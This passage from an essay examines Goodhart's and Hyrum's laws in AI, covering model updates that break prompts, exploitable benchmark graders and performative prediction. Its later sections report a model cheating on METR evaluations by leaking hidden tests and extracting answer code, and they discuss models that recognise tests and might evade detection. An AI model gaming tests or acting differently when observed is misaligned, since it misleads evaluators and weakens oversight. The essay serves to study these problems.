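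Yu and colleagues report that the GPT update, under the simpler prompt, lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements. That can't be right, because agreement fell by more than 20 points, and 28% of the roughly 58% that had been correct is only 16 points. The figures are consistent if 28.0% is a share of all judgements. In that case, the move to a new generation, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, lost nearly half of the older model's correct judgements. On the same reading, the smaller update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, for which they report 2.3%, lost about 5%.

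### A manner of conversation

People who chat with a model can also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested because they missed GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

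OpenAI had not promised any particular warmth, and it presented the new model as an improvement. Someone who misses the old model as a conversational partner can ask the new one to imitate it, but can't measure the result the way a developer can after rewriting a prompt to fix a broken product. Even if only one user in a thousand missed the old model, that would be hundreds of thousands of people for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

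The case is still an imperfect example of Hyrum's law. OpenAI withdrew a whole model, and customers complain when any popular product disappears. The dependence was also less hidden than in most software. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening probably knows they like how it talks, whereas the online shop's programmer had no idea the code needed the courier's prices in a certain order. OpenAI did eventually retire the model, which is consistent with Hyrum's law because the law predicts only that somebody will depend on a behaviour and doesn't imply that the provider has to keep it.

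### Random replies can still be relied on

Language models choose their words partly at random, but users can still rely on how often each kind of reply occurs. Randomising the order of a hash table stops programmers from relying on that order, but a model's randomness doesn't give its provider the same protection.

A randomised hash table makes many iteration orders about equally likely, so developers can't rely on any one of them. But a model's replies can vary and still be highly predictable. Suppose a model returns code without any extra text 99% of the time. A developer who tries the prompt 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing extra text, and will naturally write software that expects only code.

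A more careful developer might know about the exceptions and have the software ask again whenever a reply fails. If 99% of replies are plain code and the two attempts are independent, one request in 10,000 will fail twice. If an update then lowers that share to 90%, one request in 100 will fail twice, a hundred times as many, although the update has not introduced any new kind of reply. tianpan.co similarly describes the distribution of outputs as the real interface.

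Randomness also makes such changes harder to detect. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 99% to 97%, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 760 replies from each version. Larger changes are easier to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between the two versions, answers differed on 27% of questions.

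A provider could imitate hash randomisation more closely by deliberately varying some details, such as whether a reply uses bulleted or numbered lists. Developers who cared would soon notice and specify what they wanted. This could work where both options are equally good, but it would be a bad way to treat tone or judgement, because people want those to be consistent.

### What developers can do before an update

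The simplest defence is to keep using a fixed version, called a snapshot, but providers eventually retire these. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI maintained them for only a few months. A customer who waits until the last moment to upgrade may face the changes from several versions at once. Changes to the software that runs a model can also alter its output, according to tianpan.co. Some developers cannot choose one version for everyone. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells them to make sure their app works for people on all versions of Apple's model.

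A notice period gives developers time to prepare, but they still have to find out what will break. Apple recommends recording a prompt's output from the old version and comparing it with the new version's output. Developers should compare individual cases as well as averages, because an average can improve even when hundreds of previously right answers become wrong, as happened with Qwen2.5.

Testing works best for requirements that the developer already knows about. Yang and colleagues calculated how many replies a developer must read to discover an unknown one. If the requirement matters for a fraction *r* of requests, the model violates it in a fraction *v* of those, and the developer notices a fraction *s* of violations, then each reply has a probability *rvs* of revealing the problem. For a 95% chance of finding it, the developer has to read log(0.05)/log(1 − *rvs*) replies, and has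 to start again with every new version. With *r* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, that is 29 replies if the developer notices every violation (*s* = 1) and 59 if the developer notices only half.

Developers could also state every requirement in the prompt. This would remove much of the implicit interface, but models follow long lists of requirements less reliably. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the two models that Yang and colleagues tested met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also missed others that had no obvious conflict.

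Yang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them at every update. The prompt then needs to state only the ones the current model would otherwise miss. This seems the most sensible of these defences, although somebody still has to write the list and a reliable check for each item.

Some providers now let users require replies in a fixed data format. This would have prevented the 2023 problem with square brackets, but it does not guarantee that the content is correct.

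If the old version is still available, a developer can send the riskiest requests back to it. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases. The only clear gain was 1.8 percentage points, or three of HumanEval's 164 problems. In the other two cases, choosing requests by comparing the two versions left accuracy unchanged or slightly worse, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu picked the signals for choosing requests after seeing the results, so a developer would probably do worse in practice.

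### Can AI clients repair themselves?

Hyrum's law comes from experience with software clients that do exactly what a programmer wrote. A client that uses a language model may be more flexible. If the courier lists its fastest service first, an AI agent that reads the descriptions can still pick the cheapest. It could also handle "Refund." instead of "refund".

In the 2023 programming test, most of the June version's programs worked once the extra text was removed, which even an ordinary program could have done. Flexible clients should therefore rely less on the exact format.

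They can still rely on what a reply means, though, and failures there are harder to notice. A strict program usually produces an error when the format changes, but an agent may misinterpret the changed reply and carry on. If a new model grades relevance differently or stops warning travellers about the weather, the reply is still readable, so an agent that can adapt to new formats finds nothing to correct.

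To repair a dependency like this, an agent needs information about what the right behaviour was. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by letting automatic optimisers rewrite prompts. OpenAI's prompt optimiser and a general-purpose one gave inconsistent results across the three tasks. Giving the general-purpose optimiser a separate check for each requirement raised the average success rate by 5.8 percentage points. More attempts could also compensate for vague feedback. On code explanation, the version without separate checks nearly caught up after 60 attempts instead of nine, for the same cost.

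These optimisers worked with a fixed model, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would repair a prompt after an update. It suggests that automatic repair is practical once somebody has written the requirements down, but unwritten requirements remain the difficult part.

Repairing ordinary code may be easier, because existing tests record some of what it should do. In 2025, engineers at Google reported that language models had written most of the edits in several large internal code migrations, with developers reviewing the results. Companies can therefore update their own clients with less work, which was already the most thorough defence against Hyrum's law. But a provider that sells access to a model usually can't update its customers' code, so each customer would need its own repair agent.

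AI clients could also create new dependencies. If thousands of developers ask the same model to write code for the same API, many of them may receive code with the same mistaken assumption, and a single change to the API could then break all their programs at once. The repair agent also relies on a prompt, which might stop working when the agent's model is updated. So AI clients will probably make many breaking changes easier to fix, but there is little reason to think they will stop people from depending on unpromised behaviour.

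## What happens when a test is both a target and an interface?

A well-known benchmark is a target because developers want high scores on it. It is also an interface because models must submit answers in a form the grader can read, within whatever limits the grader happens to have. So when an evaluator fixes a test that developers have learned to exploit, the evaluator also changes an interface that their models rely on.

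### How the two laws differ

| | Goodhart's law | Hyrum's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts to what | People, a selection rule or a training process adapt to a score | Users adapt to anything they can observe in a system |
| Does anybody need an incentive? | Usually, though picking the best of several noisy scores is enough | No, habit or luck is enough |
| What people lose | The measure's information about the goal | The provider's freedom to change the system |
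| What makes it worse | More optimisation pressure | More users, more observable behaviours and more time |
| When the damage appears | While the measure stays the same | When the provider changes something |

The last row is probably the most useful. The equation for £M3 failed even though the Bank of England kept measuring £M3 in the same way. But the online shop's code worked until the courier changed the order of its prices. An evaluator who never changes a test's details protects anyone who relies on them, but also gives developers more time to exploit those details.

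The laws also differ in how many users they need. A single developer can ruin a measure that nobody else uses by optimising a poor reward model too hard, whereas Hyrum's law normally needs many users. In AI training, though, repeated attempts can take the place of many users, because each attempt is another chance to find a quirk of the grader. Training can also spread behaviour that exploits a quirk throughout the model if that behaviour is rewarded, while a user who relies on a quirk remains one user among many.

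The quirk can be almost anything. Computer Things' *Everything's an API* (2023), an issue of a programmer's newsletter, lists beeps on telephone lines, the layout of web pages, and the running time of a program, from which attackers can extract information. It also describes a 1997 circuit designed by a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the best-scoring designs and varies them. Unused parts of the circuit somehow improved the performance of the rest through electromagnetic effects. No engineer had planned this, and a replacement part with slightly different physical properties might have broken the circuit. Selecting designs by score had produced the same kind of dependence that Hyrum Wright found among programmers.

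### A grader with two accidental rules

Suppose a coding test has 100 problems. According to its documentation, a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the solution. The grader also behaves in two ways that nobody intended. It runs only the last block of code in a reply, because its author assumed there would be only one. It also stops any solution still running after ten seconds and counts it as correct unless a unit test has already failed.

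A developer has two versions of a model:

- **Version A** solves 70 problems. In 12 of those replies, it adds a short example of how to use the program, and the grader runs the example instead of the solution. It scores 58.
- **Version B** solves 60 problems and always puts the solution last. On another eight problems, it writes code that never finishes. It scores 68.

The developer releases B, although A solves ten more problems. In the notation of the head teacher's reading test, *V* is the number of problems solved, and the error *E* is −12 for A and +8 for B. Choosing the higher *V* + *E* favors a higher *E*, and here it results in a lower *V*.

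Training A on the score would push it in the same direction. Leaving out the example adds 12 points, and learning to do that is probably much easier than learning to solve 12 more problems. Training would also reinforce any endless programs that first appeared by accident. This could happen even if the developer knew nothing about either rule.

A user then notices the programs that never finish, and the evaluator fixes the grader. The grader now finds the solution wherever it appears in the reply and counts a program that doesn't finish as a failure.

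| Model | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 58 | 70 |
| Version B | 68 | 60 |
| Last year's best model | 55 | Unknown |

As with the defects in SWE-bench Pro, the repair raises one score and lowers the other, so no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones. A company that buys only models scoring above 65 would have chosen B before the repair and A after it, although neither model had changed.

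Last year's best model is no longer available to retest. It solved 67 problems if the old grader scored it 12 points too low, as it did A, but 47 if the grader scored it 8 points too high, as it did B. A's improvement over last year's model could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 23 problems.

Keeping the old replies lets an evaluator grade them again with the repaired program. Regrading doesn't help if the tasks or the harness (the software around the model) have changed, since the model might then have replied differently. It is also slightly unfair to B, which might have produced better answers to those eight problems if programs that run forever had never earned a reward.

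When METR (2026) revised the tasks behind its time horizons in January, it faced the problem of comparing new estimates with old ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR added 73 tasks. It also updated 53 and removed 15, mostly because they were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. These changes made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

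METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it joined the old estimates to the new series. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the new set of tasks and random variation between runs. Most of the revision consisted of adding tasks, so it is better evidence that old and new scores are hard to compare than of what happens when an exploited grader is repaired. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figures changed again in March, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method. So scores can change even if the tasks and answers stay the same.

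### Forecasts that change the outcome

Developers will adapt to a repaired grader too, and the evaluator may then have to repair it again. Economists have long asked whether this kind of cycle ever settles down. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it was about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an overview of later work, describes the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, and both lie between 0% and 100%, then at least one possible forecast would come true if published. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

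Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, extended this to machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Once people use the model, new data *z* follow a distribution *D*(θ), which depends on the model. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is a number for how badly the model does on *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that result from its own use:

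PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* follows *D*(θ)

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that arise once it is deployed, no other model would have a lower average loss. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data from that deployment gets the same model.

For example, suppose a traffic app forecasts that a drive along a country road will take θ minutes. A shorter forecast draws more drivers to the road, so the drive actually takes 45 − 0.5θ minutes. The loss is the squared error. If the app starts with a forecast of 20 minutes, the drive takes 35. The developer retrains the app to forecast 35, and the drive takes 27.5. The next forecasts are 27.5, 31.25 and 29.4, approaching 30, which is stable because when the app forecasts 30 minutes, the drive takes 30 minutes.

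If drivers react twice as strongly, so that the drive takes 60 − θ minutes, the forecast alternates between 20 and 40 forever. If they react three times as strongly, so that the drive takes 75 − 1.5θ minutes, the forecast goes from 20 to 45, then to 7.5, then to 63.75, and the swings keep growing. A forecast of 30 would be stable in both cases, but retraining never reaches it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the traffic example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the first case,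 ε is 0.5, and the forecast's distance from 30 halves with each retraining.

They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if even one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. This limits the theorem's use for modern AI, because a large neural network's loss does not have the simple bowl shape the theorem requires, and nobody knows ε for how developers react to a benchmark.

### Stable does not mean best

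A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the stakes are clearer in a school example. Suppose a school predicts that each pupil in a strong group has a probability of ½ + θ of passing an exam. High predictions encourage pupils, so the actual probability is ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ. In an equally large weak group, the school predicts ½ − θ. Low predictions discourage pupils, so the actual probability is ½ − 0.2 − 0.2θ.

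The stable model has θ = 0.25. It gives strong pupils a 75% chance of passing, and 75% of them pass. The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = 0.33. It gives strong pupils an 83% chance, and 77% pass. Its predictions are further from the true probabilities, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its more confident predictions make the results less uncertain. Only 23% of weak pupils pass under this model, compared with 25% under the stable one.

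Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering rather than learning. If the school's goal was to understand its pupils, the lower error is a Goodhart effect, and the weaker pupils are worse off as a result.

In some cases no single model is stable. Suppose that whenever an app puts the chance of a jam on a bridge at 50% or more, everybody avoids the bridge and it stays clear. Whenever the forecast is lower, everybody drives there and it jams. Retraining then switches the forecast between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to a mixture of models, from which the provider picks one at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that a recent result of this kind places no restriction on how the data respond to the model. An app that randomly chose between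 49.9% and 50% each day would be useless to drivers, but it would be almost stable because no single forecast would have done noticeably better on the days it recorded.

### People who want a better result

When a model decides who gets a loan or a school place, people have a reason to change the information it uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game in which one player publishes a rule and the other can change the information about themselves, with some effort or expense, before the rule applies. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books in their home because that number is highly correlated with success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

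In this game, a family gains 2 units from admission, so it will buy the books it needs if they cost less than that. Suppose a book costs 0.05 units and the school wants to admit families that already own at least 100. A family will buy up to 39 books, so the school should require 139. A family with 100 books will then buy 39 more, but a family with 99 would need 40, which would cost the full 2 units it gains from admission. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, even though many of them gamed the rule.

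This is an unusually good outcome for a proxy that has become a target, but families with 100 to 138 books have to buy books they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden on people who already deserved to pass. The school also has to know what books cost each family. If books cost rich families less relative to how much they value a place, the rule partly selects for wealth.

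Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues simulated it using credit records from 18,357 people, letting applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only a little, and diverged when they changed them a lot. Because the applicants' reactions were simulated, the experiment can't show how much real applicants would change their features.

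In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) connect gaming of this kind to Goodhart's law. They argue that performative prediction is more than a repackaging of the law, because the drivers in a traffic example manipulate nothing. This is right about the version they quote, the sentence on measures and targets. But Goodhart's original law doesn't require manipulation either, and the collapse of the £M3 equation looks like an early case of performative prediction.

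The theory is less suited to Hyrum's law. In the basic version, the data depend only on the model in use now, so bringing back an old model also brings back the old data. But customers build on an interface over time, so a provider who reverses a change after six months may break programs written in the meantime. Some researchers have extended the theory so that the data can also depend on the past, but the convergence result above doesn't cover this case. The theory also treats each round of retraining as free, although each deployment could break somebody's program and, as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* notes, often costs far more than collecting data.

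### Three ways to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
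| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

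None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the figures robust. It believes that Sol's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend.

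The proxy clearly failed, since passing a task was no longer good evidence that the model could do the work. It is less clear that METR's tasks had been a target, because METR doesn't report that OpenAI trained Sol on them, and Sol may have learned to cheat through reward hacking in other training environments. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. So the case is better evidence for Goodhart's law in automatically graded tasks generally than in this particular test.

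Hyrum's law applies to a lesser extent. Sol's exploits relied on accidental features of the tasks, and closing the loopholes would change later scores, as in the coding example. In August, METR reported that agents in a different evaluation had taken an interest in how its scorer worked.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. The table gives some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

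| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The harness matters more than the effort setting, since Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

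OpenAI had found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its own products.

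This comes close to Hyrum's law, with the model as the user and the harness as the provider. The models had come to rely on a feature of their usual environment that ARC Prize had never promised to supply. But ARC Prize hadn't taken anything away, so there was no breaking change. The test did not support what the models relied on, just as a new computer may not support a program moved from an old one.

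Goodhart's law explains less of the gap. OpenAI looked for better settings after seeing a low score, which can inflate a result just as testing many versions on Chatbot Arena can. But OpenAI reports two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. For Astra, the adapter also did better at all six effort levels that ARC Prize tested, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

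The gap misled people who compared models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its harness after OpenAI's July experiment, arguing that a common set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is reasonable, although a common set-up can still favour models that rely on fewer of the features it lacks. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, which seems better than choosing one, as long as people name the harness when they quote a score.

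### Models that recognise a test

A model can also adapt to the fact that it is being tested. Its ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose during an experimental training run. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

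Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and behaves well 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 10% of tests, it will pass 82% of all tests. If further training raises its recognition rate to 60%, it will pass 92%. Its score will have risen by ten points, but it will still behave well only 80% of the time in ordinary use.

To establish that a rise in test awareness is a Goodhart effect, researchers would have to show that the model behaves better when it believes it is in a test, and that the score has become less informative as a result. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same everywhere still gets an accurate score. Hyrum's law is relevant to the clues a model uses to recognise a test, such as an oddly tidy file or an unrealistic instruction. If the evaluator removes these clues to make the test more realistic, scores may fall even though the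 model is the same, and the new results will not be comparable with the old ones.

METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests. They would need to know how the developer trained the model and how it behaves in everyday use, which is why METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI extensively monitors how its own staff use the model.

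## How reliably do such heuristics transfer to AI?

Goodhart's evidence came from banks, and Hyrum Wright's came from the code that Google's engineers share. Applying either law to a language model is an argument by analogy. The argument is good only if the conditions that made the law work in its original setting are also present in the new one, and neither law states those conditions.

### Laws that have exceptions

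"Birds can fly" is a useful generalisation, although penguins can't. Philosophers call such claims ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma about them. "Birds can fly" is false if it means that every bird flies, but it can never be wrong if it means that every bird flies unless something prevents it. The popular version of Goodhart's law has the same problem. Taken strictly, it is false, because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks still ranked models well after years as targets. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the law impossible to disprove but also uninformative.

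The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey argue that anyone who asserts a law with an "other things being equal" clause promises to explain each exception, with evidence other than the exception itself. A defender of Goodhart's law who says that the image benchmarks were under too little pressure would therefore need separate evidence of that. This demand is fair but not strict enough. John Earman and John Roberts point out that it would also allow the law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball is an exception, but its molecular structure explains why.

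Marc Lange describes someone who says she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, first for this track and then for sunny Tuesdays in March, until she is clearly claiming nothing. Lange thinks scientific laws avoid this because people in a field share an understanding of which exceptions matter. Economists don't need to mention that a comet could upset supply and demand. Engineers have no such shared understanding of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that people now interpret it so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart could hardly have been objecting to targets in general, given his job.

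Goodhart's law is easier to test as the weaker, comparative claim that, other things being equal, more pressure on a proxy makes it a worse guide to the goal. An experimenter can apply more pressure in a randomly chosen half of the cases and compare the halves, without knowing what else affects the result.

A rule can also be useless because an equally plausible rule recommends the opposite. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, complained that the management principles of his day came in contradictory pairs, like "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost". One principle was that few people should report to each manager, and another was that decisions should pass through few levels, so people could find a principle to justify whatever they had already decided. Simon illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department. One would add a chief inspector and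 a head nurse because the health officer was overloaded, with all eleven employees reporting to him. The other would abolish those two posts as an unnecessary layer.

Simon still thought the principles were useful as a list of things to consider, much as an architect considers closet space without designing the whole house around it. He wanted research into how much weight each consideration deserves in a given situation.

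Postel's law, an old rule for programs that exchange data, is to be strict about what you send and tolerant about what you accept. Arvid Kahl and Patel disagree about whether it holds for AI, but their advice would lead to much the same practice. Kahl, a software entrepreneur, argued in The Bootstrapped Founder's *How AI Changes Famous Laws in Software and Entrepreneurship* in March 2025 that AI reverses the law. He recommends giving a model plenty of context and being very strict about the code that comes back. Patel, in *Laws of LLMs and Agents*, keeps the original law and recommends being "liberal in what you accept from the model", but also says programs should validate, repair or reject the model's output before anything relies on it.

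The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies rules of thumb for which the conditions of success are better known. *Why Heuristics Work* discusses the 1/*N* rule, which is to divide money equally among *N* funds. In a study of seven investment problems, none of 12 more sophisticated methods beat it. Those methods fitted the previous ten years better but predicted the future worse, because some of what they had fitted was noise. The rule's advantage is greatest with very uncertain returns, many funds and little past data. With 50 funds, the other methods would have needed 500 years of data to overtake it.

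Goodhart's and Hyrum's laws are descriptions, while 1/*N* is a rule for making decisions. But people draw advice from the laws, such as never to reward a metric, or to treat every behaviour as a promise. Whether that advice works should depend on the situation, as it does for 1/*N*. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, call this an empirical question for heuristics in general.

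### Which conditions does AI change?

Goodhart's law applies only when the proxy differs from the goal, there is pressure to raise the proxy, and there is an easier way to raise it than achieving the goal. When somebody picks the best of many noisy scores, luck can produce a high score without progress toward the goal. Hyrum's law applies only when a system has many users, they can observe its behaviour, and that behaviour stays the same long enough for them to rely on it.

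| Condition | Usual effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Gap between proxy and goal | Little effect by itself. The gap is small if a program can check the whole goal, and large if the goal is a helpful answer. |
| Pressure on the proxy | Stronger, because training reinforces high-scoring attempts over thousands of rounds. |
| Cheap way to raise the proxy | Could go either way. Models find more tricks but also get better at honest work. |
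| Many users | Stronger for a popular model. A particular prompt may have only one user. |
| Observable behaviour | Stronger, because users notice tone and judgement as well as format. |
| Stable behaviour | Could go either way. Individual replies vary, but their frequencies hold steady until the provider changes the model. |

Loopholes matter a lot in training because training reinforces rewarded attempts. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts exploit a loophole and 50% solve the problem as intended. Only about 2% of the rewarded attempts exploit the loophole. If the problem is so hard that only 1% of attempts solve it as intended, half of the rewarded attempts exploit the loophole. Greater capability therefore makes a model safer on a given task if it increases intended solutions faster than exploits, but developers tend to give more capable models harder tasks.

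Hyrum's law predicts that customers will come to rely on a model's quirks, and replacing the model more often gives them less time to do so with each version but doesn't reduce the total number of problems. Suppose a customer has a 1% chance each month of starting to rely on some quirk, and every new version removes the quirk. If the provider replaces the model once after two years, about 214 of 1,000 customers will have a problem. If it replaces the model every six months, with a new quirk each time, about 59 customers will have a problem at each update, for a total of about 234 problems over the two years.

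So AI increases the pressure on proxies and the amount of behaviour users can observe. Its effect on the other conditions depends on the task, which is a reason to distrust any general claim that the laws have become stronger or weaker.

### Three views of the old laws

Milan Milanović, who wrote a book of 56 laws of software engineering, thinks they are as relevant as ever because they are "about people under pressure" (Milanović 2026, *The 20 Software Engineering Laws*). He adds in an interview that Goodhart's law is worse now because a model can write 500 lines of code in a second (Tech Lead Journal, *Software Engineering Laws Every Developer Must Know in the AI Era*). This is a good argument about employees, who can now pad a metric with almost no effort.

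The argument is weaker for training, where a program, rather than a person under pressure, exploits the proxy. Asked by the interviewer whether AI had made any of the laws less relevant, Milanović said he didn't think so. It would be surprising if all 56 laws about code, schedules and teams were still as relevant after such a large change in how people write software.

Thomas and Uminsky's argument in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) does cover training. Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a measure of error, so the measure is the target by definition, and they conclude that Goodhart's law is increasingly relevant. But their definition establishes only that training puts pressure on the measure. If that pressure were enough to make the measure fail, no trained network would be any good at what its developers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao's changed-layout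 puzzle, where the reward matched the goal, is a counterexample.

Kahl thinks AI changes how much effort goes into the work that some of the laws describe. Under Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that everybody has to coordinate with everybody else, and five people form 10 pairs while ten people form 45. Kahl suggests that an extra AI agent might speed a project up if agents can build, run and check their own code. He doesn't discuss Goodhart's or Hyrum's law, but his reasoning also applies to them. People use proxies because measuring the goal takes a lot of work, and they fear breaking changes because repairs do too. If AI made both easy, the two laws could remain true but matter much less.

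An agent checks its code against tests, which are a proxy, so easy checking helps only if the agent hasn't learned to pass the tests without doing the work. Kahl himself is cautious enough to read every line that AI writes for his product, and he concludes that most of the old laws still apply.

Kahl and Milanović disagree about how AI will affect Hofstadter's law, which is that work always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kahl thinks several agents working at once might overcome this. Milanović expects AI to make the problem worse, because people see how quickly AI writes the first 90% of a program and forget how long integration, testing and unusual cases take. Neither has measured the effect. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised commits far more than releases, which fits Milanović's explanation, though releases still increased.

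A third view is that a law predicts nothing if it can explain every failure afterwards. Gigerenzer criticises psychologists for using labels without formal definitions, because such labels "can account for almost everything". Patel writes that every performance indicator for an AI agent "silently mutates into a specification of how to game it", but doesn't say how often or how soon. A defender can therefore use the law to explain any gaming that occurs, and can say that an indicator the agent hasn't gamed just hasn't been gamed yet.

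This criticism is right about the laws as people usually quote them. But a vague warning can still be worth acting on when the precaution is cheap. If a £1 precaution would prevent a £1,000 failure, it is worth taking as long as the chance of failure is above 0.1%. Google's engineers were in roughly this position when they added randomness to absl::Hash with almost no overhead, so they did not need to know how many programs would otherwise have relied on its order. Preserving every quirk of a product is often much more expensive relative to the failure it would prevent. If the precaution costs £500, the chance of failure has to be above 50%, and neither law is precise enough to show whether it is.

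### Why collected stories overstate both laws

Much of the evidence people cite for these laws comes from stories about failures. Suppose companies turn 1,000 metrics into targets and 100 of them fail. If people write about half of the failures and 1% of the successes, they will produce 50 stories of failure and nine of success. A reader would see a failure rate of about 85% when the real one is 10%.

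Looking for a law after something has gone wrong adds to the problem. In the Tech Lead Journal interview, Milanović says he began collecting laws when he found that other people had already named the problems he was having. He advises people to read his book once, then look up the relevant law when a problem occurs. This is a sensible way to find advice, but it leaves out the occasions when a law's conditions were present and nothing went wrong. With 56 laws, people can also easily find one that fits. If each had an independent 5% chance of fitting an unrelated failure, at least one would fit 94% of the time.

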